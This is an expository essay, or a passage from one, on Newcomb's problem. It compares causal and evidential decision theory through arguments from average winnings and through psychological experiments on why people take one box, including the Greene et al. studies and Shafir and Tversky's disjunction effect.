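Which choice wins more on average depends on which long runs of games you compare. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* is a dialogue in which a one-boxer and a two-boxer argue over this. A one-boxer should expect a run in which the million is there 90 per cent of the time, and a two-boxer should expect one in which it is there 10 per cent of the time. Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 per game within each run, but one-boxing is ahead by $799,000 per game if you compare a one-boxer's run with a two-boxer's. Gallow's two-boxer concludes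 that the sign of a rational chooser is how much wealth they create in the long run, not how much they have.

Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post that shares its title with Lewis's paper, sides with the two-boxers but admits to having no neutral justification. Schwarz compares people for whom everything outside their control is the same, while Ahmed compares people who have the same information. Each way of grouping people already contains the answer its defender wants, so Schwarz thinks arguments of this type always beg the question.

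### Games in which EDT loses

If average winnings are a guide to rationality, they should also count against EDT when its followers do badly, as they do in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Someone who would leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million usually finds the million there. Followers of EDT and CDT would take both boxes, so they usually find the million missing. Yet few one-boxers like Ahmed conclude that they ought to leave the $1,000.

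Schwarz also describes a betting game from Frank Arntzenius in which followers of CDT do better. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 per cent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. EDT recommends the Red Sox either way, because a winning bet on them gains $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet loses $1 instead of $2. CDT recommends the Yankees. On average, Yankees bettors gain 70 cents a game and Red Sox bettors lose 70 cents.

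Ahmed answers that the relevant outcomes are those a bettor can foresee on the evidence available at the time. Someone who knows that the bet will win can foresee $2 from the Red Sox and only $1 from the Yankees. Schwarz replies that judging a choice by its expected payoff, given the chooser's evidence and the choice itself, is simply applying EDT.

In a game that Wells devised, followers of EDT lose money before they have learned anything. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000 in a box. You can take the box free or buy it for $3,000, and you get the same contents either way. A predictor who knows what is in the box then forecasts whether you will buy it, and sets a light:

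- If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is "free", the light is on.
- If the box holds the invoice and the forecast is "buy", the light is off.
- In the other two cases, a second coin toss decides.

You may look at the light before you decide about the box, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking. With a perfect predictor, EDT values the two ways of getting the box like this, leaving out the $2,000 fee:

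| What you know | Buy the box | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| You have not seen the light | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| The light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| The light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Suppose the light is on. If you buy, the predictor foresaw it, and after a forecast of "buy" the light is on only if the box holds the cheque. You can therefore count on $6,000 minus the $3,000 you paid. If you take the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the invoice. So EDT recommends buying when the light is on and, by similar reasoning, also when it is off.

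Before seeing the light, a follower of EDT hopes not to buy the box, but she knows that she will buy it if she looks. So she pays the $2,000 not to look, takes the box free, and loses $1,000 a game on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 a game on average. A fair coin determined what was in the box, so neither had better prospects than the other.

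One defence of EDT is that its follower loses only because she can't bind herself in advance to look and then take the box free. Wells answers that a follower of CDT can't bind herself either, and still does better. Ahmed gives his own reply in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). On Weatherson's summary, he argues that the two players are not in equivalent situations when they decide about the fee, because each expects to follow a different theory afterwards. Weatherson points out that the players of Newcomb's problem also have different expectations, since the follower of CDT expects an empty box and the follower of EDT expects a full one. If different expectations make a comparison unfair, the argument from average winnings is unfair too.

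Weatherson's own game is meant to avoid Ahmed's objection. The player sees how a coin has landed and then says "up" or "down". A demon that has predicted the player's strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, tries to guess which way it landed. On heads any theory recommends "up", which pays 400 if the demon guesses wrong and 40 if it guesses right. On tails EDT recommends "down", for an almost certain 44. But following that strategy always reveals how the coin landed, so the player gets only 40 on heads and averages 42. A version of CDT that Gallow has defended recommends "up" on tails too. The demon then has to guess blindly, and the player averages 127.

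If the 400 were any sum below 60, followers of EDT would win more on average. But the two theories disagree only about what to do on tails, where that sum can't be won. Weatherson concludes that followers of EDT cannot coherently appeal to average winnings. The appeal doesn't establish that CDT is right either, and CDT does badly in some games too. In one of Spencer's games, a predictor puts $100 in whichever of two boxes it expects you not to take, and you can have $40 in an envelope instead. If you are undecided between the boxes, each seems to be worth $50, so CDT recommends taking one of them. People who take a box nearly always find it empty.

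### Two professors

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play, shows how easily the appeal of good average results can shift from one side to the other. Professor Causey, who follows CDT, keeps sticking a finger into electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brains of people who approach and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks anyone who touches it and gives a slightly worse shock to anyone who doesn't. If it predicts no touch, it shocks nobody and plays a pleasant tune for anyone who touches it. Touching is better in both cases, so Causey touches every outlet and gets a shock every time. Students who leave the outlets alone are unharmed, and nobody has ever heard the tune.

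Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT, points a stun gun at a visitor, Ms Neutra, for Neutra's own good. Last week a device predicted whether Evidentia would fire today. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave Neutra twenty shocks, and otherwise it left her alone. Firing is therefore evidence that Neutra was not shocked last week. Neutra remembers what happened and knows that another shock can't help her. When she tries to tell Evidentia, Evidentia covers her own ears, because either answer would remove her reason to fire. When their roles are later reversed, Evidentia agrees that it would be rational and kind of Neutra to shoot her, but hopes that Neutra won't.

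Neutra thinks both professors are "bonkers". Elga feels some of the same pull but thinks it must be misleading in at least one case, because the situations differ only in superficial details. Touching the outlet corresponds to taking both boxes, and firing the gun to taking one. Anyone who thinks Causey's record of shocks proves him irrational should, by the same reasoning, want Evidentia to fire. Elga concludes that each side needs both an attractive theory and an explanation of why the opposing intuitions are so tempting.

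The argument from average winnings still has a true premise, which is that one-boxers win more. Schwarz agrees that if you could decide before the prediction which kind of player to be, you should decide to be a one-boxer. But the argument does not get from there to a verdict on someone already facing the boxes without assuming EDT. It may well explain why some people take one box with no mistaken belief about causes, simply because they want to be in the group that gets rich. Elga, though, suspects that something else affects our judgement of the professors. We may never quite believe that the outlets are special, and if there is a serious chance that they are ordinary, CDT too implies that Causey should leave them alone.

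## The tacit belief that the choice affects the money

Elga's suspicion about the outlets applies to the boxes too. Someone can agree that the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and still half-believe that taking it alone helps to put the million there. As Price and Liu note in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, CDT would also recommend one box given that belief, so the person's choice doesn't show that they find EDT attractive.

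*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such a belief could come from a rule of thumb, which is to treat two things as causally connected if they almost always go together. Someone who follows this rule can choose as if their choice affected the money without ever thinking that it does. This is close to what the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had called quasi-magical thinking. The rule works well in everyday life. If a lamp comes on nearly every time you press a switch, you can use the switch without knowing anything about the wiring. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box nearly always find a million in it, so someone following the rule would treat the choice like the switch.

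### Two experiments

Greene and colleagues tested people's choices in two online experiments, using a story without boxes. You are on a game show, and the host offers you $1,000. Before the show, a machine predicted whether you would take it. If it predicted that you would refuse, the show paid $1 million into your bank account; otherwise, the show paid in nothing. You can't check your account until later. The machine has made 2 million predictions and has never been wrong. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing and taking it to two-boxing. The story follows a version that Joyce adapted from the philosopher Howard Sobel.

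Participants had to answer questions about the payoffs before they chose. In the first experiment, they answered two questions, one about refusing when the machine had predicted a refusal and one about taking the money when it had predicted that. The questions in the second experiment also covered the cases in which the machine was wrong, and a new sentence in the story explained that the machine bases its prediction on information it collects about you before you arrive.

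| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment site | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
| How the machine predicts | Not explained | From information collected before the show |
| Payoff questions | Two, with the machine right in both | Four, covering every outcome |
| People recruited | 343 | 320 |
| People excluded | 244 | 228 |
| People remaining | 99 | 92 |
| One-boxers | 84 (84.8%) | 31 (33.7%) |
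| Two-boxers | 15 (15.2%) | 61 (66.3%) |

The researchers had predicted a one-box majority. They found a large one in the first experiment but a two-box majority in the second. The gap of 51 percentage points between the experiments (95 per cent confidence interval about 39 to 63) is far too big to be due to chance.

The exclusions are a bigger worry than the sample sizes. Each experiment excluded about 71 per cent of its recruits for not following the instructions, failing an attention check, or answering a comprehension question wrongly. Some of the comprehension questions were about an unrelated story involving a pill. The results therefore describe the most careful 29 per cent of people who do online surveys for about a dollar. That is partly a strength, since we would learn little from people who misunderstood the payoffs.

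But the extra questions could have removed one-boxers without changing anyone's mind. Someone who assumes that the money follows the choice may answer wrongly when asked what they would have if they refused the $1,000 and the machine had predicted that they would take it. (The answer is nothing.) Such removals can't easily explain the whole reversal. To turn the first experiment's 84 to 15 into the second's proportions only by removing one-boxers, the questions would have had to remove about nine in ten of them. That would have raised the exclusion rate from 71 to about 93 per cent, unless the people on Prolific were much more careful in other ways, but the rate hardly changed.

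### Why the majority changed

The story, the payoff questions and the recruitment site all changed between the experiments, so we can't tell from the results how much each one mattered. Greene and colleagues think the questions mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their predictor worked and had still found a one-box majority. They argue that asking people what happens when the machine is wrong makes it vivid that the million is already either in the account or not. People then stop treating the correlation as a causal link, and most take the $1,000.

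The questions could also have worked without changing any belief about causes. The first experiment's questions covered only the outcomes in which the machine is right, which make one-boxing look good in Schmidtz and Wright's second table. The second experiment had participants work out all four outcomes, which could have led them to the dominance argument. Someone drawn to one box by the average winnings might find that argument persuasive even if they had never believed that their choice affected the money.

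None of the payoff questions asked whether the choice could influence the prediction, so the experiments never measured the belief that Greene and colleagues use to explain the results. The added sentence also may not have removed that belief entirely. Greene and colleagues concede that a determined reader could take the machine's "information" to include facts from the future, though they doubt that many did. A better test would vary the added sentence and the extra questions separately, recruit everyone from one site, and ask participants afterwards what they thought their choice could affect.

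The one-box majority is fragile, and a mistaken belief about causes plausibly explains some of the one-boxing in the first experiment, though the results don't show how much. But 31 people in the second experiment still refused the $1,000 after working out every payoff correctly.

### What two-boxers would like to learn

Greene and colleagues also investigated what motivates two-boxers. Causal decision theorists often explain their choice by distinguishing an act's news value from its efficacy. In an imagined dialogue, Joyce's causal decision theorist wishes she would refuse the money, because that would be good news about her, but decides to take it because refusing would not cause anything good. Joyce thinks the conflict between news value and efficacy explains why people feel torn. If ordinary two-boxers reason like this, they should hope to find out that they had one-boxed.

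After choosing, participants imagined waking the next morning, after "a hard night on the town", unable to remember what they had chosen. They then said which choice they would rather learn they had made.

| | Preferred to learn they had two-boxed | Preferred to learn they had one-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxers, first experiment | 9 | 6 |
| One-boxers, first experiment | 8 | 76 |
| Two-boxers, second experiment | 56 | 5 |
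| One-boxers, second experiment | 1 | 30 |

Most two-boxers preferred to learn that they had two-boxed (56 to 5 in the second experiment). Greene and colleagues conclude that two-boxers without philosophical training generally don't make Joyce's distinction, and must two-box for some other reason.

The result also makes it harder to count these two-boxers as followers of CDT. In the story, learning that you took the $1,000 should make you almost certain that there is no million in your account. Preferring to learn this makes sense only if you ignore the machine's record or think it no better than a coin toss. But someone who does either should take the money under EDT as well as CDT. Of the 92 people in the second experiment, 86 made the choice that they said they would like to learn they had made, which is EDT's rule for choosing.

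These participants may not all have been followers of EDT. They answered the question about news just after choosing, and many may have understood it as a question about whether they stood by their choice. Still, Greene and colleagues go too far when they say that people's intuitive judgements "are in line with causal decision theory". Most participants in the second experiment chose as CDT recommends, but their other answers give no sign that they did so for CDT's reasons.

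The experiments also tested whether future bias is a motive for two-boxing. Many people are *future-biased*, meaning that they prefer their pleasures to be still to come and their pains to be over. Two-boxers say that the prediction is in the past and that nothing can be done about it, so they might care less about the past in general. The experiments used the pill story to measure future bias and found no connection. In the first experiment, 40 per cent of two-boxers and 36 per cent of one-boxers were future-biased. In the second, 38 per cent of two-boxers and 42 per cent of one-boxers were.

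### A doubt of one in a thousand

The philosopher Dilip Ninan offers an explanation of one-boxing in *Illusions of Influence in Newcomb's Problem*, an unpublished manuscript that Ninan dates to 2006. As Greene and colleagues summarize it, anyone facing the boxes should give at least some small credence (degree of belief) to the hypothesis that their choice affects the contents. With so much money at stake, that small credence is enough for CDT to recommend taking one box.

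The amount of doubt required is easy to work out. Let c be your credence that your choice settles what is in the closed box, so that the million will be there if you take one box and won't be if you take both. You give the remaining credence, 1 − c, to the hypothesis that your choice has no effect. Let p be the probability that the million is there if that hypothesis is true. Then CDT's formula gives

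U(one box) = cM + (1 − c)pM

U(both boxes) = cK + (1 − c)(pM + K) = K + (1 − c)pM

The term (1 − c)pM appears in both lines, so it drops out when you subtract one from the other:

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = cM − K

One-boxing is therefore better whenever

c > K/M

In the standard case, the threshold is 0.001. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that their choice makes no difference to the money should still take one box, because its expected value is higher by $10,000 − $1,000 = $9,000. This holds for any value of p, so it doesn't matter how confident they are about what they will do.

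The influence doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that, if your choice does affect the contents, it makes them match with probability R instead of with certainty. The threshold becomes

c > K / ((2R − 1)M)

which is 0.00125 when R is 0.9. If you set c to 1, this turns into EDT's own condition for one-boxing, (2R − 1)M > K. That is what one would expect, because a person who is certain that their choice influences the money in this way has both causal and evidential reasons to take one box.

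You can think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that your choice affects the money without taking backward causation seriously. *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak, 2005) discusses Phyllis McKay's argument that the predictor's extraordinary reliability should weaken your belief that your choice has no influence. You might come to suspect "some very cleverly arranged cheating". If an accomplice can slip the money in or out after you choose, taking one box causes you to get the million.

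A perfect record is evidence of a trick of this kind. If a trick would work every time and an honest forecaster would be right nine times in ten, fifty correct predictions in a row multiply the odds of a trick by about 194. An initial probability of one in 100,000 rises to about one in 500, which is already above the threshold. A record meant to show how good the predictor is can thus give a follower of CDT a reason to take one box.

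Ninan also argues that evidential intuitions don't explain why people take one box. If people thought it rational to choose the act that would be good news, they should think so in medical cases with the same structure too, but most people apparently don't favour giving up smoking in the smoking lesion case.

But a small doubt about causes should affect the smoker as well. In Schwarz's toy model, smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −10, so the smoker should give up only if there is more than a one-in-ten chance that smoking causes cancer. For most people, cancer is far more than ten times as bad as missing a minor pleasure. If it is a thousand times as bad, the threshold is 0.001 again. Smoking does cause cancer in reality, and readers who know this will find it hard to keep their doubt below that threshold just for the sake of a story. So if slight doubts explained people's intuitions,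 they should also incline people towards giving up smoking.

The rule of thumb about correlations may explain the contrast better. In the smoking story, a gene explains the correlation, while Newcomb's story usually leaves the predictor's success unexplained. Slezak quotes the philosopher Ellery Eells, who thought that much of our inductive reasoning presupposes that a high correlation has a causal explanation. Readers who expect a causal explanation and don't find one in the story may fall back on the simplest one, that the choice affects the money.

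The second experiment is also hard to explain by Ninan's calculation. If participants chose in this way, each of the 61 two-boxers must have been more than 99.9 per cent sure that their choice had no influence. A sentence about the machine and two more questions about payoffs are unlikely to have made them that sure. More probably, people either treat the choice as a cause or don't, and ignore doubts as small as one in a thousand. Ninan's argument is stronger as a point about CDT than as psychology. It shows that a careful follower of CDT could take one box in anything resembling a real case, so we can't tell from one-boxing alone which theory someone follows.

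### Choices as interventions

Psychologists have also studied more generally whether people treat their own choices as evidence. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but if you push the needle down yourself, its position is no longer evidence about the weather. Pushing the needle is an *intervention*, which replaces whatever normally determines its position. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, argue that people think of their own deliberate choices as interventions. A smoker who thinks this way will not see the decision to smoke as a sign of having the gene.

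Hagmayer and Sloman, in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, tested this idea in four experiments. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure of the situation rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices and interventions similarly. *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures* (Nichols and Danks, 2007) describes similar results from an earlier study by Hagmayer and Sloman. People wanted to perform an action when they learned that it caused a good outcome, but were comparatively indifferent when they learned that a hidden third factor caused both the action and the outcome.

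The researchers in that earlier study told participants what caused what, whereas Nichols and Danks had 48 students learn it from examples. The students saw a series of flowers treated with one fertilizer, the other, both or neither, and then chose a fertilizer for their own flower, earning a dollar if it bloomed. In one condition, only one fertilizer had any effect, and 45 of the 48 students chose it. This is weaker evidence for CDT than it looks, because the useless fertilizer wasn't correlated with blooming either, so a follower of EDT would have made the same choice.

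The students were much worse at describing what they had learned than at using it. On a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 meant no effect, they gave the useless fertilizer an average of −23, as though it stopped flowers from blooming. Evidently, people can make good choices based on causal beliefs they can't describe accurately. Someone might therefore sincerely deny that their choice affects the closed box and still choose as if it did.

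Hagmayer and Sloman's results count against the idea that people naturally follow EDT. Someone who sees their choice as an intervention, and who accepts that the predictor relied on their earlier habits or brain state, has no reason to treat taking one box as a sign that the million is there, and should take both. So if people generally see their choices as interventions, those who take one box probably believe that their choice affects the money. This indirectly supports Greene and colleagues' explanation.

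Thinking of choices as interventions may also explain why Newcomb's problem in particular would encourage the belief that the choice affects the money. Scientists use interventions to find out what causes what. If patients who are assigned a drug recover and patients who are not assigned it don't, the drug probably causes the recovery, because the assignment doesn't depend on anything else that might explain the difference. The predictor's record consists of deliberate choices. Anyone who thinks of those choices as interventions, and then hears that they match the contents of the box nearly every time, has what would normally be excellent evidence that the choices determine the contents. In the smoking story, by contrast, people may imagine a correlation among smokers who never deliberated about whether to smoke.

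Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, whose proposal Schwarz discusses in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, suggest that everyone should use EDT's formula and that the dispute between EDT and CDT is over whether to regard the act as an intervention. If you regard your choice as an intervention, the probability of a million is the same whichever choice you make, and EDT's formula recommends both boxes. On this view, one-boxers use the same formula but don't regard their choice as an intervention. But in Newcomb's problem the predictor has to be just as accurate about people who have thought hard and chosen freely as about anyone else. Anyone who accepts this condition has to give up the idea that choosing breaks the link between the act and the prediction.

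### Whether the problem can rule the doubt out

The obvious objection is that the terms of Newcomb's problem exclude this doubt. Nozick said in 1969 that he would not consider influence backwards in time. Neal adds the condition that participants' evidence about the set-up is so strong that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken. When c is zero, CDT recommends taking two boxes, so a person who takes one because of a lingering suspicion is responding to a different problem.

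Slezak makes a related complaint about McKay, who he says is "not at liberty to re-tell the story" so as to remove the mystery. For Slezak, an unexplained link between choice and money defines the problem. He compares asking how the predictor manages it to looking for the hidden trick in an Escher drawing of an endlessly climbing staircase. Slezak concludes that the problem is incoherent and that neither choice is right.

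The objection is sound as a point about what you should do in Newcomb's problem. It has less force against an explanation of why people feel drawn to one box, because stipulating something in a story doesn't determine how readers react to it. People jump at horror films although they know that nobody is in danger. The condition is also unusually demanding, because readers must be more than 99.9 per cent sure that there is no trick and no influence, in a situation where anyone would normally suspect one.

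Huw Price would go further and deny that the stipulation makes sense. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, by Schwarz, attributes to him the view that if you believe the contents of the box depend evidentially on your choice, you must also believe that they depend on it causally, regardless of the stipulation. One-boxers who think that their choice affects the money would then be right. The drawback is that causal decision theorists would have to treat causation as partly subjective, much as Lewis treated chance. Price and Liu present this as one side of a dilemma for them. Most two-boxers would refuse, since they think it is a plain fact that nothing you do today can alter what someone put in a box yesterday.

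A better way to test the explanation is to make the predictor's method so ordinary that nobody would suspect the choice affects the money. In a case Schwarz describes, you have just taken a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes. The transparent box holds $10, the closed box holds either $1,000 or nothing, and whatever you take goes to your favourite charity. The experimenter tells you that you faced the same choice yesterday, after taking the same pill, and that the $1,000 is there today only if you took one box then. You have watched other people do this on successive days, and each person chose the same way every time.

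Your choice is still strong evidence about the contents, because you are the same person as yesterday, with the same information, so the correlation gives you no reason to suspect a hidden influence. If people who were drawn to one box in the original problem now took both, that would suggest that a tacit belief about causes had explained much of the attraction. If they still took one, their choice would need another explanation. Ninan's might not work, since with these sums people would have to think there was more than a one in a hundred chance that they could change what they did yesterday, and few people would think that.

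## Reasoning while the outcome is unknown

A person can take one box without believing, even tacitly, that the choice affects the money. They may not have asked themselves what they would do if they knew the closed box was full, or if they knew it was empty. In either case they would take both boxes. But because they don't know which case they are in, they think about neither and instead compare a likely million with a likely thousand.

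Shafir and Tversky proposed an explanation of this kind in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). They called such thinking *nonconsequential* because people choose without working out each option's outcome in each possible state of the world.

### The disjunction effect

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage made the *sure-thing principle* an axiom of rational choice. Under this principle, if you would prefer x to y after learning that an event had happened, and also after learning that it had not, you should prefer x to y when you don't know whether it happened. A *disjunction effect* is a pattern of choices that violates this principle.

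In one example from *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Shafir asked 98 students to imagine that they had already played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could play it again. 69 per cent said they would play again if they had won and 59 per cent if they had lost, but only 36 per cent if they didn't yet know the result.

Tversky and Shafir thought that people in such cases have a different reason for their choice under each outcome. A winner can afford to lose $100, and a loser has a chance to recover the loss. Someone who doesn't know the result isn't clearly aware of either reason, and may not notice that one of them must apply. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* reports that people obeyed the principle once they became aware of their preference under each outcome.

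The experiment closest to Newcomb's problem used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical game, each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 85 and the cooperator 25. Defecting earned a player 10 more points if the other cooperated and 5 more if the other defected, so it dominated cooperating, just as two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

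Shafir and Tversky had people play such games without knowing the other player's move, and also after learning what it was. *QuLBIT* (2020), a paper on models of decision-making, gives the rates of defection, from which the rates of cooperation follow:

| What the player knew | Defected | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 97% | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 84% | 16% |
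| Nothing about the other player's move | 63% | 37% |

The same people played the same games in all three versions, so these percentages put a lower limit on how common the effect was. Players who would cooperate after learning the other's move can account for at most 3 + 16 = 19 per cent of the choices. Players cooperated 37 per cent of the time when they didn't know the other's move, so in at least 18 per cent of cases someone cooperated who would have defected whichever move they had learned of.

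Generosity or a sense of fairness can't easily explain this. A player who wants to be fair has most reason to cooperate after learning that the other player has cooperated, yet only 16 per cent did. Shafir and Tversky thought that players see the game differently while they don't know the other's move. All four outcomes seem possible then, and the best one for the pair is that both cooperate. Once players know the other's move, only two outcomes are left, and defecting gets them the better one.

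The same shift of view can happen in Newcomb's problem. While the box is closed, the likely results stand out, a million dollars for one-boxers and a thousand for two-boxers, as in Schmidtz and Wright's table of correct and incorrect predictions. Once you know what is in the box, you can only compare having the extra $1,000 with not having it. But Tversky and Shafir's explanation of the gamble fits Newcomb's problem less well. A gambler has different reasons for playing after a win and after a loss, whereas the reason for taking both boxes is the same whether the closed box is full or empty.

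### Later tests of the effect

The effect has held up better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the gamble. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found it again in Shafir and Tversky's game by asking players what they thought the other player would do instead of telling them. It also appeared in a version with unequal payoffs and in a game that was not a dilemma. The original result is therefore less likely to have depended on some peculiarity of how people think about cooperation.

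Anton Kühberger, Danuta Komunska and Josef Perner repeated the gamble in 2001 and did not find the effect. *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (2017) reports that it varies with culture. The effect seems to be real in some settings, but it may not appear in every setting where people are uncertain.

Researchers also disagree about what the effect shows. Some think that it breaks the law of total probability, which for the prisoner's dilemma is

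P(defect) = P(defect | other cooperates) × P(other cooperates) + P(defect | other defects) × P(other defects)

This makes the overall rate of defection a weighted average of the rates in the two cases. If those are 84 and 97 per cent, the average can't be 63 per cent. Some researchers have responded by modelling these choices with mathematics from quantum physics.

*Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) instead explains the results with ordinary probability. It argues that earlier work often confused two readings of the events that describe the opponent's choice. The 84 and 97 per cent are rates among players who *knew* the other player's move, while the law, applied to players who don't know it, concerns what the other player actually did. Knowing the move can change how people choose, so the three figures don't contradict each other. The results are therefore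 consistent with the law of total probability, but the players still violate Savage's principle, which is about how a person's preferences with knowledge should fit those without it.

### The program from MIT

Shafir and Tversky also ran a version of Newcomb's problem, and Neal quotes the instructions. After several dozen questions about games, 40 participants had one last chance to collect points. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. Participants read that a program "developed recently at MIT" had analysed their choices during the session and predicted what they would do next. They also read that 92 per cent of people who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 per cent of those who took both. Participants told the person in charge their choice before pressing a key to see the result, so that the program could not change its guess.

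Twenty-six participants (65 per cent) took only Box B, and 14 took both boxes. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 78 per cent, so this is weak evidence that even a majority would take only Box B.

A follower of EDT would have taken one box without hesitating:

V(Box B only) = 0.92 × 250 = 230 points

V(both boxes) = 0.17 × 250 + 20 = 62.5 points

A follower of CDT would have needed more than a slight suspicion that the choice affected the contents to take only Box B. Suppose any such influence was as strong as the reported record implied. Taking only Box B would then mean giving up 20 points to raise the chance of 250 points by 75 percentage points, which is worth 187.5 points. A participant would have needed to think the influence more than about 11 per cent likely (20 ÷ 187.5), whereas with the usual sums a probability of about one in a thousand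 is enough. Ninan's calculation is therefore a poor explanation of this result, unless many participants seriously suspected a trick.

Shafir and Tversky suggested that the disjunction effect may explain why people take one box. Their trial did not test this directly, because no participant could see what was in Box B before choosing. The argument relies instead on the problem's similarity to the prisoner's dilemma, where 37 per cent of players cooperated when they didn't know the other's move. In Newcomb's problem, 65 per cent took one box. Participants faced uncertainty in both problems, but only Newcomb's problem came with a record of choices matching outcomes. The payoffs also differed, so the gap has no single explanation, but the record itself may well have attracted people to Box B.

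Neal doubts that the participants faced a real Newcomb problem. They earned about $6 on average for the session, and Neal puts the stakes of the last question at around a dollar. For that sum, people may care about things other than money, such as whether the program predicted them correctly. They also had little reason to think hard or question what they read. The experiment took about 40 minutes, including the earlier questions, and participants may have felt that they should answer promptly. Newcomb's problem allows ample time to deliberate, and people who answer quickly may not reach the dominance argument.

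The claim about the program was also false, because neither the program nor its record existed. Neal accepts that this may not matter, since participants seem to have believed the claim and people can only choose based on what they believe. He also regards the unequal accuracy (92 per cent for one-boxers and 83 per cent for two-boxers) as a minor flaw. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have predicted about 70 per cent of the choices correctly. But as Neal points out, they picked the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on, so it would probably do worse with new people.

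Ahmed objects that the participants, who knew their own initial inclinations, may have taken the program to be detecting whatever caused them. If so, the tickle defence applies to the participants as it does to the smoker, and EDT, like CDT, would have recommended taking both boxes.

Neal agrees that this would follow, but sees little reason to think participants understood the program this way. The instructions mentioned only "the pattern of your preferences", and someone who remembers their own answers still doesn't know what a program would infer from them. If Ahmed is right, though, the one-boxing is harder to explain, because twenty-six people would have given up 20 points against the advice of both theories. A failure to think the problem through would be one of the few explanations left.

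### Quasi-magical thinking

Shafir and Tversky attribute the one-boxers' choices to quasi-magical thinking. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014), a paper on the evolution of cooperation, contrasts this with magical thinking, in which a person explicitly believes that an action affects something it can't. A quasi-magical thinker only acts as if they believed this. A participant might accept that the program had already made its prediction and still feel that they shouldn't spoil things by being greedy.

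The idea of quasi-magical thinking goes further than the claim that people don't think each case through. Someone who has only skipped that step might change their choice when reminded of it, but a quasi-magical thinker is positively attracted to one box and could remain so after the reminder.

According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, Shafir and Tversky held that without backward causation there are no grounds for taking one box, and concluded that the 65 per cent who did so were thinking quasi-magically. Their argument assumes CDT. A follower of EDT also takes one box, without believing that the choice affects what is inside, and can give the calculation above as a reason. To show that one-boxers are thinking quasi-magically, you would need evidence other than their choice.

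*Evolving useful delusions* mentions one possible source of such evidence. People in a prisoner's dilemma are more optimistic about the other player's cooperation if they have already decided to cooperate themselves. This could come from a feeling that their own cooperation will bring about the other player's. It could also be a sensible inference, since people who know little about a stranger may reasonably treat themselves as a sample of people in general. In the typical game above, EDT recommends cooperating if you think the other player's move has more than a 57 per cent chance of matching yours, whichever you choose.

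### Acts that signal good news

An earlier experiment gives better evidence that people will do something because it would be a good sign. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water. According to *Self-Deception In Psychology*, a popular account of the experiment, the students believed the study was about the psychological and medical aspects of athletics.

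Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe the procedure. The students kept an arm in the cold water until they could no longer stand the pain. The experimenters then told them about an inborn heart condition that meant a shorter, less healthy life, and said that doctors could diagnose it from the effect of exercise on tolerance for cold. Some students were told that a bad heart increased tolerance, and others that it reduced it. Charts showed how long people with each type of heart tended to live. The students then rode an exercise bicycle for a minute and put the arm back in the water.

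Most of the students changed how long they held an arm in cold water, in whichever direction they had been told meant a healthy heart. Exercise alone can't explain this, because students who had heard opposite stories changed in opposite directions. They all presumably knew that holding an arm in the water for longer does nothing for an inborn heart condition.

The experiment has the same structure as the smoking lesion, with the type of heart in place of the gene. Ninan took people's apparent willingness to smoke in that case as a sign that they don't choose an action because it would be good news. Yet when Quattrone and Tversky put people in a medical case that seemed real, most did what would be good news about their hearts. What people say about an imaginary smoker may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do about their own health.

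An important difference from Newcomb's problem, however, is that most of the students denied trying to change their tolerance. If they had admitted it to themselves, the second result would have lost its value as a sign of health, since anyone can keep an arm in the water longer on purpose. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them believed they had not tried, but unconsciously believed they had. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, thinks the unconscious belief is unnecessary to explain their behavior. On Mele's account, wanting to be healthy can lead people both to shift their tolerance and to believe that they didn't.

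On either account, the students got good news only by hiding from themselves where it came from. One-boxers don't need to do this, because the predictor is supposed to be just as reliable about people who choose deliberately. Taking one box is still good news when you know exactly why you are doing it. The experiment makes it more plausible that the wish for good news attracts people to one box, but it doesn't show that one-boxers are deceiving themselves.

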